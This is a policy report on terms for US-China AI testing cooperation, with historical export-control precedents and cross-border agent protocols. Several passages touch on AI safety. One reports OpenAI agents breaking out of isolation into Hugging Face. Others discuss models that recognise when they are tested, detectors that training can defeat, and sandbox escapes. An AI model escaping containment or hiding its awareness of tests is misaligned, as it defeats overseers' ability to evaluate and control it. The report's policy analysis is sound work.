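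A Chinese journal has questioned the purpose of one US proposal for such testing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. When Beijing Cultural Review translated the proposal in September, its editors called it a product of "confrontational" thinking and said the alleged threats served to lobby for suppressing China. Their introduction, which Huxiu republished, did not target CAISI, but CAISI is the part of the department that would do the assessments. A Chinese engineer could also object on technical grounds that nobody outside the US government can check the private software test that counted so heavily against V4.

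### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese developers regularly compare their products with American ones, mostly as advertising. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but the model performed significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyberattacks, hijacking or safeguards. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory did something closer to CAISI's work, publishing tests of American and Chinese models for dangers such as cyberattacks and self-replication.

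A Chinese laboratory that gets around the regional bans to test Claude or GPT can at best use them as a customer would, with the filters on. It can freely download and modify American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but those are not the models that worry Beijing.

The American advantage has limits. Published weights don't reveal the training data or the developer's unreleased models. A House Homeland Security Committee report on Chinese models (2026) warns that they can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The advantage also begins only when the weights are released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the planned release of K3's weights. The testers ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. They based its overall cyber score on a single set of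 41 tasks, so the score was less certain than those of other models.

Washington could lose its testing advantage altogether if Chinese developers begin to keep their best models closed, because CAISI would then have to ask for access, as Chinese testers already must. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that Chinese government support had helped open-weight models considerably but was not guaranteed to continue.

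### Exchanging test methods

The easiest term is the one Bessent said he expected, an exchange of best practices for testing models before release. Engineers from both governments and the main laboratories could meet two or three times a year to explain how they set up tests and what went wrong. Some of this needs no agreement. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has drafted a guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and a Chinese institute could submit public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

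At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that technical exchanges could improve safety practices before either side accepts binding limits. According to China Daily, he thinks the best near-term outcome may be "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He suggested exchanges on how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, how to test a model that recognises when it is being tested, and how to build a sandbox (a closed environment for risky experiments) that a model can't escape. These subjects are well chosen, because OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and a Chinese developer would have as much reason as an American one to prevent a repeat.

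The objection to sharing test methods is that they also reveal their owner's weaknesses. An engineer who explains how an agent escaped is describing a flaw that may still exist in other laboratories. Even a list of tests shows which dangers a government takes seriously and which it has overlooked. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former US officials see a benefit in this, because safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can likewise conclude that the talks give them insight into Washington's advances and vulnerabilities.

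Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, help separate useful exchanges from dangerous ones by asking whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor. They judge evaluation methods riskier to share than general protocols. The clearest example is a method for getting the best performance out of a model. Evaluators learned that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores, and developers then built the idea into their products.

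| What the two sides exchange | How a rival could misuse it | Suitable for an early exchange? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting formats, numbers of attempts, rules for recording settings | Hardly at all | Yes |
| General software for running tests | By hiding malicious code in it, which open publication makes harder | Yes |
| Principles of sandbox design | By planning an escape or an intrusion, if the details are specific | Yes, without details of working systems |
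| Ways to detect that a model recognises a test | By training a model to hide its awareness better | In part |
| Prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability | By making its own models stronger | No |
| Questions and scoring for weapons or hacking ability | By using the score as a target when training such a model | No |
| Tests against copies of a country's real infrastructure | By learning how to attack it | No |

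The paper's reasoning also applies to models that recognise when they are being tested, though the paper does not discuss them. The two sides could tell each other that such models exist and roughly how often they recognise tests. They would be wise to keep their best detection methods private, because a developer could train a model to defeat a known detector without making the model any safer.

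Exchanging protocols would benefit both governments and demand little of either. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same Brookings event that arms control is the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the data for it. He suggested discussing standards, principles and guidelines. An exchange of protocols fits that advice and needs no new law. But it could remain general indefinitely, since neither side would have to apply anything it heard.

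### Running the same tests and comparing results

Under the next term, CAISI and a Chinese institute would agree on tests, run them separately and exchange the scores. The protocol would also have to specify the model version, the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of text the model may produce, because such settings can affect the scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends. It also put the model at 21% on ExploitBench in its own report but at 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later, perhaps because the settings differed.

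Shared testing software would help. CAISI already runs many of its tests on Inspect, a free program from UK AISI that a Chinese institute could also use. Bucknall and colleagues think sharing such software carries less risk than sharing methods for drawing out a model's abilities.

The institutes could begin with models that both can download, such as GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss. If they got the same scores, each would have some reason to believe the other's figures for models it could not test itself. If the scores differed, they could look for the cause without asking a company for secrets. Loss-of-control tests in a simulated office network would suit this stage better than biology tests, because they don't need to include anything about real weapons.

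The need to keep test questions secret makes the later stages harder. Developers can train on public questions, and neither government will hand over its private ones. Each institute could write half of a new set and keep it sealed until an agreed day, when both institutes would run the whole set once. After that, both sides would know the questions, and the institutes would have to write more. When CAISI ran the Chinese half on a closed American model, the prompts would also pass through an American company's servers.

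China would gain more than the United States from the comparison. It would see results for closed American models with the filters off, which its own testers cannot obtain. CAISI would learn less about Chinese models it has already downloaded, but it would get an independent check on its methods and see which dangers Chinese testers look for. The American companies would have to consent, since CAISI tests their unreleased models under voluntary agreements. They might agree more readily to publishing a single score than a transcript showing how their model carried out an attack.

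### Testing by a third country's institute

A third country could test models that the US and China don't want to show each other. UK AISI has the skills and already tests both American closed models and Chinese open-weight ones. But Britain is a close American ally, and UK AISI publishes joint assessments of Chinese models with CAISI, so Beijing is unlikely to consider it neutral.

Testers from Singapore might be easier for both sides to accept. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation developed Project Moonshot, a testing program that an international network of AI safety institutes used in a pilot exercise alongside another program, Inspect. The network includes the United States but not China. Under an agreement, an American and a Chinese developer would each let the Singaporean testers use a model on the developer's own machines with the filters off. The testers would run tests that both governments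 had approved and send both the same short report, stating, for example, that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts. The transcripts would stay with the testers or the developer.

Beijing would learn something reliable about closed American models without trusting CAISI. Washington would learn little new if the Chinese models were already public, so it would probably insist on unreleased ones. Both governments would also rely on one small institute to keep secrets. Its staff would have unfiltered access to strong models from both countries, making the institute an attractive target for spies.

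Export controls are a legal obstacle to this testing. As written, the June export order would have immediately cut off even a British tester's access. The US Commerce Department would have to exempt a named institute in advance, and China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) might need to do the same if its final export rules covered testing abroad. Neither government would need a new statute to grant an exemption, but either could withdraw its exemption in the middle of a test.

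### Hosted access before release

The most demanding term would let testers from one country examine an unreleased model in the other country, on the developer's machines. They would send queries and perhaps fine-tune a temporary copy, but they would not take the weights with them.

This could already have worked with one Chinese model. In August, Z.ai said that its new GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On its page for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber abilities had "developed faster than we expected". CAISI could have spent the first ten days of the delay testing the model on Z.ai's servers and the last four discussing the results.

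Fine-tuning would have been the most useful test, because measuring only how well an open-weight model refuses requests reveals little about how dangerous it will be after release. If a few hours of extra training on Z.ai's machines had made GLM-5.3 much better at carrying out attacks, Z.ai could still have kept the weights private.

Z.ai would face delay and the risk that the American government, which calls China an adversary, would leak or exaggerate what it found. China might ask for similar access to an unreleased American model in return. Anthropic refused a Chinese request for Mythos in April, and distillation gives American companies a further reason to refuse. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack, they ran ten attempts and allowed 100 million tokens for each. The same test of an American model could use up to a billion tokens, while American agencies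 accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions in total. Many of those tokens would be the model's own earlier work, which it rereads as it goes, but the rest would show step by step how it attacks a network.

If the developer released only the scores and kept the transcripts, testers would struggle to tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the software crashed. A better compromise might be to let testers read the transcripts in a supervised room without being able to copy them. Casper and colleagues point to similar secure research environments, backed by legal duties of confidentiality, in other audited industries.

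Testers also have secrets to protect. A government that asks a foreign model about nuclear weapons or its own power grid reveals what it knows and fears, because the developer can read every prompt that reaches its servers. Bucknall and colleagues cite early experiments with environments that keep test data private, and CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data without seeing all of it. These methods might eventually allow tests in which the developer's weights and the tester's questions both stay secret. The tester would also want proof that the developer later released the same model that was tested.

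Neither side is likely to start with terms for testing each other's models. Beijing could more easily direct a Chinese company to cooperate than Washington could direct an American one. But a promise of access to Chinese models in exchange for nothing would be hard to defend in Beijing. Washington might have to offer something from another clause in return, such as notice before it restricts Chinese models.

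### Accepting each other's results

Under mutual recognition, each country would accept safety test results issued in the other, so developers would not have to repeat the tests. American and European drug regulators accept each other's factory inspections in this way, although each still decides which medicines to approve. The United States and China have no comparable arrangement for AI, and they differ widely on what makes a model safe.

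China's existing review mainly covers content, while CAISI focuses on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In July, Chinese authorities began building a state-led safety benchmark, but it addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

The two systems conflict on political content, so no certificate could cover it for both governments. An answer that follows the Communist Party's official line would help a developer satisfy China's internet regulator but would also raise the model's censorship score at CAISI. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

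CAISI's mandate would also be an obstacle. The office, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), lists among its tasks evaluating "adversary" systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". A Chinese official would find it hard to explain why Beijing should accept certificates from an office with that mandate.

Recognition could also help American companies more than Chinese ones. A waiver of China's mandatory review could save an American company time if it ever wanted to enter the Chinese market, but the United States has no equivalent mandatory test to waive for Chinese developers.

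The two governments could instead recognise individual measurements. Each would accept that the other's institute had run a specified cyber test correctly and obtained the stated score, then decide for itself whether that score was acceptable. CAISI already does part of this on its own initiative. It reproduced some of the results DeepSeek and Z.ai published, to check that it was running their models properly, then used its own tests for everything else.

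## Earlier deals on access to computers, satellites, source code and chips

American companies and officials have tried several of these terms on other goods. Since the 1970s they have supervised computers inside China, guarded satellites at Chinese launch sites, let Chinese officials read Windows source code, and sold chips under licence. The two governments have also had an agreement on scientific research since 1979.

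### Supercomputers under supervision

In 1976 the Ford administration let the American company Control Data sell China computers for processing seismic data, mainly in the search for oil. The computers could also help design weapons, so Washington attached conditions to this and later sales. The supplier might have to keep its own staff at the site, control who used the machine, read the log of jobs and report any that didn't match the declared purpose. Chinese state media still tell of an American computer, imported by the oil ministry in the 1980s, that Chinese engineers could use only in a glass-walled room under foreign supervision.

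In November 1993, the Clinton administration approved the best-known sale to China's weather service, an $8 million Cray supercomputer. The approval came on the eve of Bill Clinton's first meeting with President Jiang Zemin, so it was also a diplomatic gesture. Refusing would have achieved less than before, because China's National University of Defense Technology had finished its own supercomputer, the Galaxy-II, in 1992, and weather forecasting was one of its uses.

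Close supervision was practical while China had only a few powerful computers. From 1996 the United States relied mainly on performance limits, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters could sell China computers below the limit without a licence.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in China (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers in China (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
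| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limits rose because ordinary computers became much faster. By 1999 Apple was selling a desktop, the Power Mac G4, that exceeded the original military limit. Buyers could also link several permitted machines to get the power of a forbidden one. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, a December 2000 report by the audit office of the US Congress, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gave this linking as a main reason MTOPS was no longer a useful measure.

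A fixed score in an AI agreement would go out of date in the same way, probably faster, which is a reason to tie the limit to the best downloadable model instead.

### The dispute over end-use checks

Once exporters could ship most computers without on-site supervision, the US government relied on buyers' promises. In 1997 American officials learned that a Sun Microsystems computer sold for civilian scientific work had gone to a military institute in Changsha. China returned it after the US protested. Later that year Congress required exporters to give notice before selling China any computer above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second), and required the Commerce Department to check on each one after delivery.

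Beijing saw inspections by American officials on its soil as an infringement of its sovereignty. The two governments agreed in June 1998 on a procedure for checking American computers in China, but a House select committee found it close to worthless in its Cox Report, declassified in May 1999. Beijing treated American requests as non-binding and chose the date of any visit. A Chinese ministry would carry out the check, Americans could attend only by invitation, and nobody could check a computer more than six months after it arrived. By the committee's count, China had acquired more than 600 high-performance American computers.

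In the next audit, *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used* (January 2004), GAO found that over three years the Commerce Department had checked about 6 percent of the licences it had granted for countries of concern. Officials who got inside a building often failed to check whether the buyer was keeping to the licence's conditions, and some lacked the technical training to do so. GAO named China as the most notable example of a country that limited access.

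In April 2004 the Commerce Department and MOFCOM, its Chinese counterpart, agreed on a procedure for end-use visits in an exchange of letters called the End-Use Visit Understanding. MOFCOM arranges the visits, and its officials accompany the American officials. Beijing found the word "visit" easier to accept than "inspection", and Washington could offer smoother high-technology trade in return. American officials gained regular access, but a buyer who hears of a visit in advance has time to prepare for it.

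Delays continued despite the understanding. In October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, it would put the company concerned on its Unverified List, which makes American suppliers wary. After another 60 days it could move the company to the Entity List, which cuts off most American technology. Cooperation improved, and in August 2023 the department removed 27 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after completing its checks. China had by then accepted checks in principle for 25 years, but they became much easier to carry out once a refusal led to an automatic penalty for a Chinese company.

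A similar rule could support the testing clauses, so that a developer would lose whatever access the agreement had given it if its government blocked an agreed test for 60 days. Suppliers of models used online would not need visits. An American developer could use its own servers to read a Chinese hospital's requests, much as a supplier's staff once read the job log of a computer in China.

### Satellites under guard

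On 17 December 1988 the two governments signed a technology safeguards agreement that let China launch American-made satellites on its Long March rockets. Satellite operators wanted cheap launches, and the 1986 Challenger disaster had taken the space shuttle off the commercial market. A separate trade agreement the following month protected American rocket companies by limiting China to nine international launches through 1994 and requiring it to charge prices comparable to Western ones.

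The safeguards agreement allowed American companies to share the data needed to fit a satellite to a Chinese rocket, but not to help China design, operate, modify or repair the rocket. At the launch site, American staff controlled access to the satellite around the clock. If a launch failed, China was to return the satellite's debris without studying it.

These arrangements mostly prevented access to the satellites. AsiaSat 1, the first American-built satellite launched on a Chinese rocket, reached orbit in April 1990, and many others followed. But the Cox Report described private security guards sleeping on duty, and the Defense Department had no monitors at three launches in the mid-1990s because the export licences did not require them.

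The more serious leak came from conversations after failed launches. In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded while carrying Apstar 2, a Hughes satellite. In February 1996 another tipped over just after lift-off and crashed near a village, destroying Intelsat 708, a Space Systems/Loral satellite. According to the Chinese government, six people died. American staff could not reach the wreckage for about five hours, and they never recovered the satellite's encryption boards, which may well have burned.

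Insurers would not cover the next launch until independent experts had reviewed China's explanation of the Intelsat crash. Loral organised a committee, which included engineers from Hughes. The Chinese investigators had traced the failure to one part of the guidance system, but the committee told them their explanation was incomplete and suggested they look at another part. In May 1996 Loral sent a draft of the committee's report to China without the required State Department licence. Hughes had already discussed the Apstar failure with Chinese engineers, with the approval of a Commerce Department official who had not consulted the State or Defense departments.

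The Cox Report concluded that both companies had deliberately broken export control law and had helped China make its rockets, and potentially its missiles, more reliable. In a December 1999 critique, Stanford University scholars found factual errors and exaggerated conclusions in the report. The later launch record fits either view. No Long March launch failed outright for 15 years after August 1996, but Chinese engineers had strong reasons to fix their rockets anyway, and nobody can separate the effect of their own work from that of the American advice.

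Congress put communications satellites back under the stricter controls for weapons from March 1999 and required a separate licence for any investigation of a failed launch. In 2002 Loral agreed to pay $20 million, and in 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million. Launches of American satellites in China soon stopped. European manufacturers then built satellites without controlled American parts and sold them to China. In a law for the 2013 fiscal year, Congress relaxed the rules for other countries but kept the ban on launches in China.

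The AI incident channel could lead to the same kind of conversation. Suppose a Chinese company's agents escaped into American networks because of a flaw in the company's sandbox. American engineers would want to help find the flaw, and their explanation might also teach the company how to run much larger groups of agents. A first notice carries little of this risk because it only has to include what the other side needs to protect itself. The risk comes from the joint review afterwards. The two governments should decide beforehand what the engineers may discuss and who must be in the room, rather than leave that to the companies, since Loral and Hughes, as customers, had a strong interest in making the rocket work.

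### Reading the code of Windows

On 28 February 2003 Microsoft signed an agreement with the China Information Technology Security Certification Center (CNITSEC), a state body that tests software, to let the Chinese government inspect the source code of Windows, the human-readable code that programmers write. Microsoft had announced its Government Security Program the month before and had already signed agreements with Russia and NATO. Foreign governments feared that Windows contained backdoors for American intelligence, and Linux, a free operating system whose code anyone could read, was becoming a serious competitor.

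The program was free and covered then-current versions of Windows, including 2000 and XP. Approved officials read the code through a secure connection protected by smart cards. They could read about 97 percent of it this way, according to press reports, and had to visit Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle to see the rest. They could build their own security features on top of Windows, but could not change Windows itself or reuse its code. That September, CNITSEC opened a laboratory in Beijing for the work.

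The inspections probably earned Microsoft some goodwill, but it did not last. In May 2014, a year after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, China's central government procurement office excluded Windows 8 from a purchase of computers. In 2017 Microsoft and a state-owned Chinese company announced a Chinese government edition of Windows 10 that let officials use their own encryption. By 2024, according to the Financial Times, procurement guidelines for government agencies favoured Chinese operating systems over Windows.

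Inspection could not have removed every doubt. Windows had tens of millions of lines of code, and a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary mistake. Inspectors would also have had to build Windows themselves and compare the result with the copy on a ministry's computers to be sure that copy came from the code they had read. Microsoft updated Windows regularly, so any approval soon applied to an old version. Beijing also wanted a Chinese software industry, and inspecting Windows could not create one.

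Americans also worried, because CNITSEC has close ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. A 2009 State Department cable, later published by WikiLeaks, raised the possibility that access to the code could help Chinese hackers. No public evidence shows that it did. In August 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to some Chinese participants in a different program, which gives security companies early details of software flaws.

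Access to an AI model's weights would give Chinese officials even less reassurance than access to source code. A programmer can follow source code line by line, but nobody can yet read a frontier model's weights and list everything the model might do. American developers would also risk more than Microsoft did, because weights are worth more to a thief than most source code. Anyone who stole them and had the right computers could run the model at once.

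### The science agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Agreement in Washington on 31 January 1979, a month after the two countries established diplomatic relations. The agreement committed them to cooperate on the basis of "equality, reciprocity and mutual benefit". It listed agriculture, energy, space, health, the environment, earth sciences and engineering as fields for cooperation, and allowed for others. Scientists could exchange data, visit each other's institutions and carry out joint projects. Separate agreements between agencies would set the details.

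Some of the results were excellent. In the 1990s the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Beijing Medical University followed almost 250,000 Chinese women to test whether folic acid pills prevented serious birth defects of the brain and spine. Among women who took the pills as directed, the rate of these defects fell by 79 percent in northern China and 41 percent in the south. Many countries have since added folic acid to flour.

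The two governments renewed the agreement roughly every five years, usually with little public attention. By 2023, members of Congress were arguing that it helped China's military and that Chinese agencies did not share data equally. The New York Times had reported in 2018, for example, that China had withheld samples of the dangerous H7N9 flu virus from American researchers for more than a year. The Biden administration extended the agreement twice for six months while it negotiated, then let it lapse in August 2024.

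On 13 December 2024 the two governments signed a protocol that extended the agreement for five years from the date it lapsed, to August 2029. According to the State Department, the new version covers only basic research between government agencies and does not support work on critical and emerging technologies. It also added protections for researchers and stronger terms on transparency and data sharing. Republicans in Congress criticised the timing, five weeks before Donald Trump took office. Neither government appears to have ended the agreement, so it should still be in force in 2026.

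The agreement could support only a small part of what an AI deal might cover. The US government counts AI among its critical and emerging technologies, so commercial access to frontier models is well outside the agreement's terms. A government project on the mathematics of testing might qualify as basic research, but a lawyer could object once the scientists tried the method on a new model. The renewal shows that both governments will keep an old agreement if they can narrow it, but it took them about 16 months, even though the cooperation dated from 1979.

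### Nvidia's chips and China's missing orders

On 9 April 2025 the US government told the chip company Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to satisfy earlier export controls. Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the government began issuing licences, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the US government 15% of the revenue from such sales.

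The revenue share never became a regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, described the payment as only a government "expectation", and that Nvidia warned in a filing that any such request could expose it to lawsuits. The legal risk was real because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Some Chinese customers had licences by then, but Fortune (2025) noted that Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China in the quarter. Chinese regulators had summoned the company on 31 July to ask whether the chip had hidden "backdoors", and officials discouraged companies from buying it. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the following quarter.

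Trump then offered something better. On 8 December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to "approved customers" in China, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* recounts. The terms followed in January in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The Bureau had previously presumed it would deny such licences. It would now decide case by case, under these conditions:

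- The chip must score below 21,000 on "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of calculating speed, and below 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth. An H200 scores about 15,800 and 4,800.
- Shipments to China may not exceed half the number of the same chips shipped to customers in the United States, and may not delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
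- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

The government also found a sounder way to collect money by taxing imports, which the Constitution allows. A presidential proclamation of 14 January put a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the Bureau would still presume denial for chips shipped to China from other countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so the chips had to enter the United States for testing before they could go to China, and Nvidia would owe the duty on entry.

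Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Chinese government had noticed the same effect and wanted to reduce it.

| 2026 | American side | Deliveries to China |
|---|---|---|
| By May | Washington has approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance | None of note |
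| July | More buyers have licences | Negligible, though Chinese officials tell some companies they may buy limited quantities |
| August | Each company may reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips | First deliveries under Chinese import licences, with most of each allowance to stay outside the mainland |
| Late October | Nvidia's quarter ends, with $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China | Several large internet companies have about 10,000 chips each |
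| Early November | No change in the H200 policy | About 600,000 chips are waiting in Hong Kong |
| 17 November | Nvidia reports the quarter's sales and says it has stopped shipping | No further shipments planned |

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported the situation in July, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the August deliveries. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, described the Hong Kong stockpile. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion would pay for only roughly 90,000 chips at about $27,000 each, the price reported in late 2025. Nvidia may have sold many of the other stockpiled chips in earlier quarters, or may not have counted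 them as sold yet.

Chinese companies wanted the chips. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, a server with eight H200s sold in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that complied with the export rules. But Beijing wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology, and officials preferred companies to run their models on Chinese processors and save the H200s for training. Washington's permission therefore led to few sales until Beijing also approved them.

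In AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress, by then interim chief executive, gives no reason for the halt and does not say whether it is permanent. An offer of American models could also stall after US approval. If Washington allowed Anthropic or OpenAI to serve Chinese banks, China's internet regulator could decline to approve the models, and American negotiators would have made a concession without gaining access to the market. They should ask Beijing to commit to approvals in the same clause that allows the sales.

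### The rule of 16 November

Under the physical controls, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in Malaysia. Pressure to close this well-known gap grew in November, when attention turned to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also sells computing power from Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

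On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The rule counts the chips in linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work among them. It also applies if the centre had other customers when it bought the chips and took on Chinese ones later.

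The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Trump left for Asia on the day the department issued the rule, which took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, so it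 was asking Beijing to cooperate on safety when it had just helped to write new limits on Chinese computing.

According to Tang, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back earlier restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it." American officials had apparently delayed one restriction to protect the relationship and then announced a much wider one just before a summit. That timing was not simply the result of one department acting without another's knowledge. Xi still met Trump, and they talked about AI. Beijing seems able to keep a safety dialogue going while Washington changes the terms of trade, but a Chinese company would be unwise to build a product on access that could end so suddenly.

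### When the product is a file

A chip can be in only one place at a time, and a company with 10,000 H200s cannot copy them to get 20,000. American officials can count chips at a border, test a sample and later visit the building where they are installed. When China sent the Sun computer back from Changsha, Sun's customer no longer had it.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who found the file on the right computer in the right hospital would not know whether other copies existed. Even if the hospital deleted the file in front of the inspector, someone could already have copied it. Copying is also quick. At one byte per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in 16 seconds. Moonshot's Kimi K3, at about 2.8 terabytes, would take around four minutes on a 100-gigabit-per-second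 line.

Online use of a model is closer to renting a chip, but customers keep something in both cases. A user of a closed model can save its answers for distillation. A developer who trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia before the November rule keeps the finished weights even after losing the account.

The supplier has two advantages. A stolen or copied frontier model loses much of its value within months as better ones appear, whereas the know-how from a rocket review can be useful for decades. Limits on chips also restrict what people can do with copied weights.

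American law currently controls hardware more tightly than model weights. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the export control category that the Biden administration created in January 2025 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule of November 2026 formally removed the category. The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did with Anthropic's in June, but a general clause on weights would need a new rule.

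## Terms for AI agents and content labels that work across both countries

AI systems in the two countries can connect without anyone handing over weights, chips or source code. Companies have already built much of what AI agents need to work together. China requires its own format for labels on AI-made content, while American companies mostly use a different one.

### An order from Suzhou to Ohio

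Suppose a pump maker in Suzhou uses an AI agent to buy 2,000 pressure sensors, at about $25 each, from a supplier in Ohio whose own agent handles sales. The agents run on different models, and neither company lets the other see how its agent works.

The purchasing agent first has to find the sales agent. In April 2025, Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for dealings between agents. Each company publishes an "Agent Card" at a fixed address on its website (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). This small file lists what the agent can do, where to send requests and how to log in. This system works well if the buyer already knows the supplier's website, but A2A has no worldwide directory of agents (Jones and Blount, *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, 2026).

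Proving identity is harder. An Agent Card can carry a digital signature, which shows that nobody has altered the card and that its author holds a particular key, but not that the author works for a registered company. This matters to the supplier because some pressure sensors are useful for enriching uranium. In 2012 American prosecutors charged a sales manager at MKS Instruments' Shanghai subsidiary over thousands of such sensors, exported under licences obtained in other companies' names. He pleaded guilty. A Chinese standard published this year would give the purchasing agent an identity code from a registrar that has verified it, but the Ohio supplier has no agreed way to check that code.

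The supplier also needs to know that the agent is allowed to spend its owner's money. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets the pump maker attach a signed authorisation, such as one to buy up to $60,000 of sensors before the end of January. If the supplier's agent needs further approval, it can pause the A2A task until a manager in Suzhou responds. None of these protocols checks whether American law permits the sale. The supplier must check whether the buyer is on the Entity List and whether this sensor needs an export licence, and the Commerce Department can fine it even for an honest mistake. Industries can add required fields to A2A through extensions, so an extension for export controls could require the buyer's legal name, the final user and the purpose, but there does not seem to be an agreed one yet.

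The exchange of messages is the best-developed step. The order becomes a "task" with its own number, and the sales agent can ask for missing details, suggest a substitute sensor or report progress. Each agent reads its own company's stock records through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. If the purchasing agent used only the protocol in the new Chinese standard, somebody would have to build a gateway to translate its messages into A2A.

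The agents could use the Universal Commerce Protocol for checkout and AP2 to prove that the buyer agreed to the purchase. AP2's backers when Google announced it in September 2025 included two companies with Chinese connections, Ant International and UnionPay International. But AP2 does not replace the bank. A Chinese bank will normally ask for trade documents before it converts yuan into $50,000, so an employee may still have to upload an invoice.

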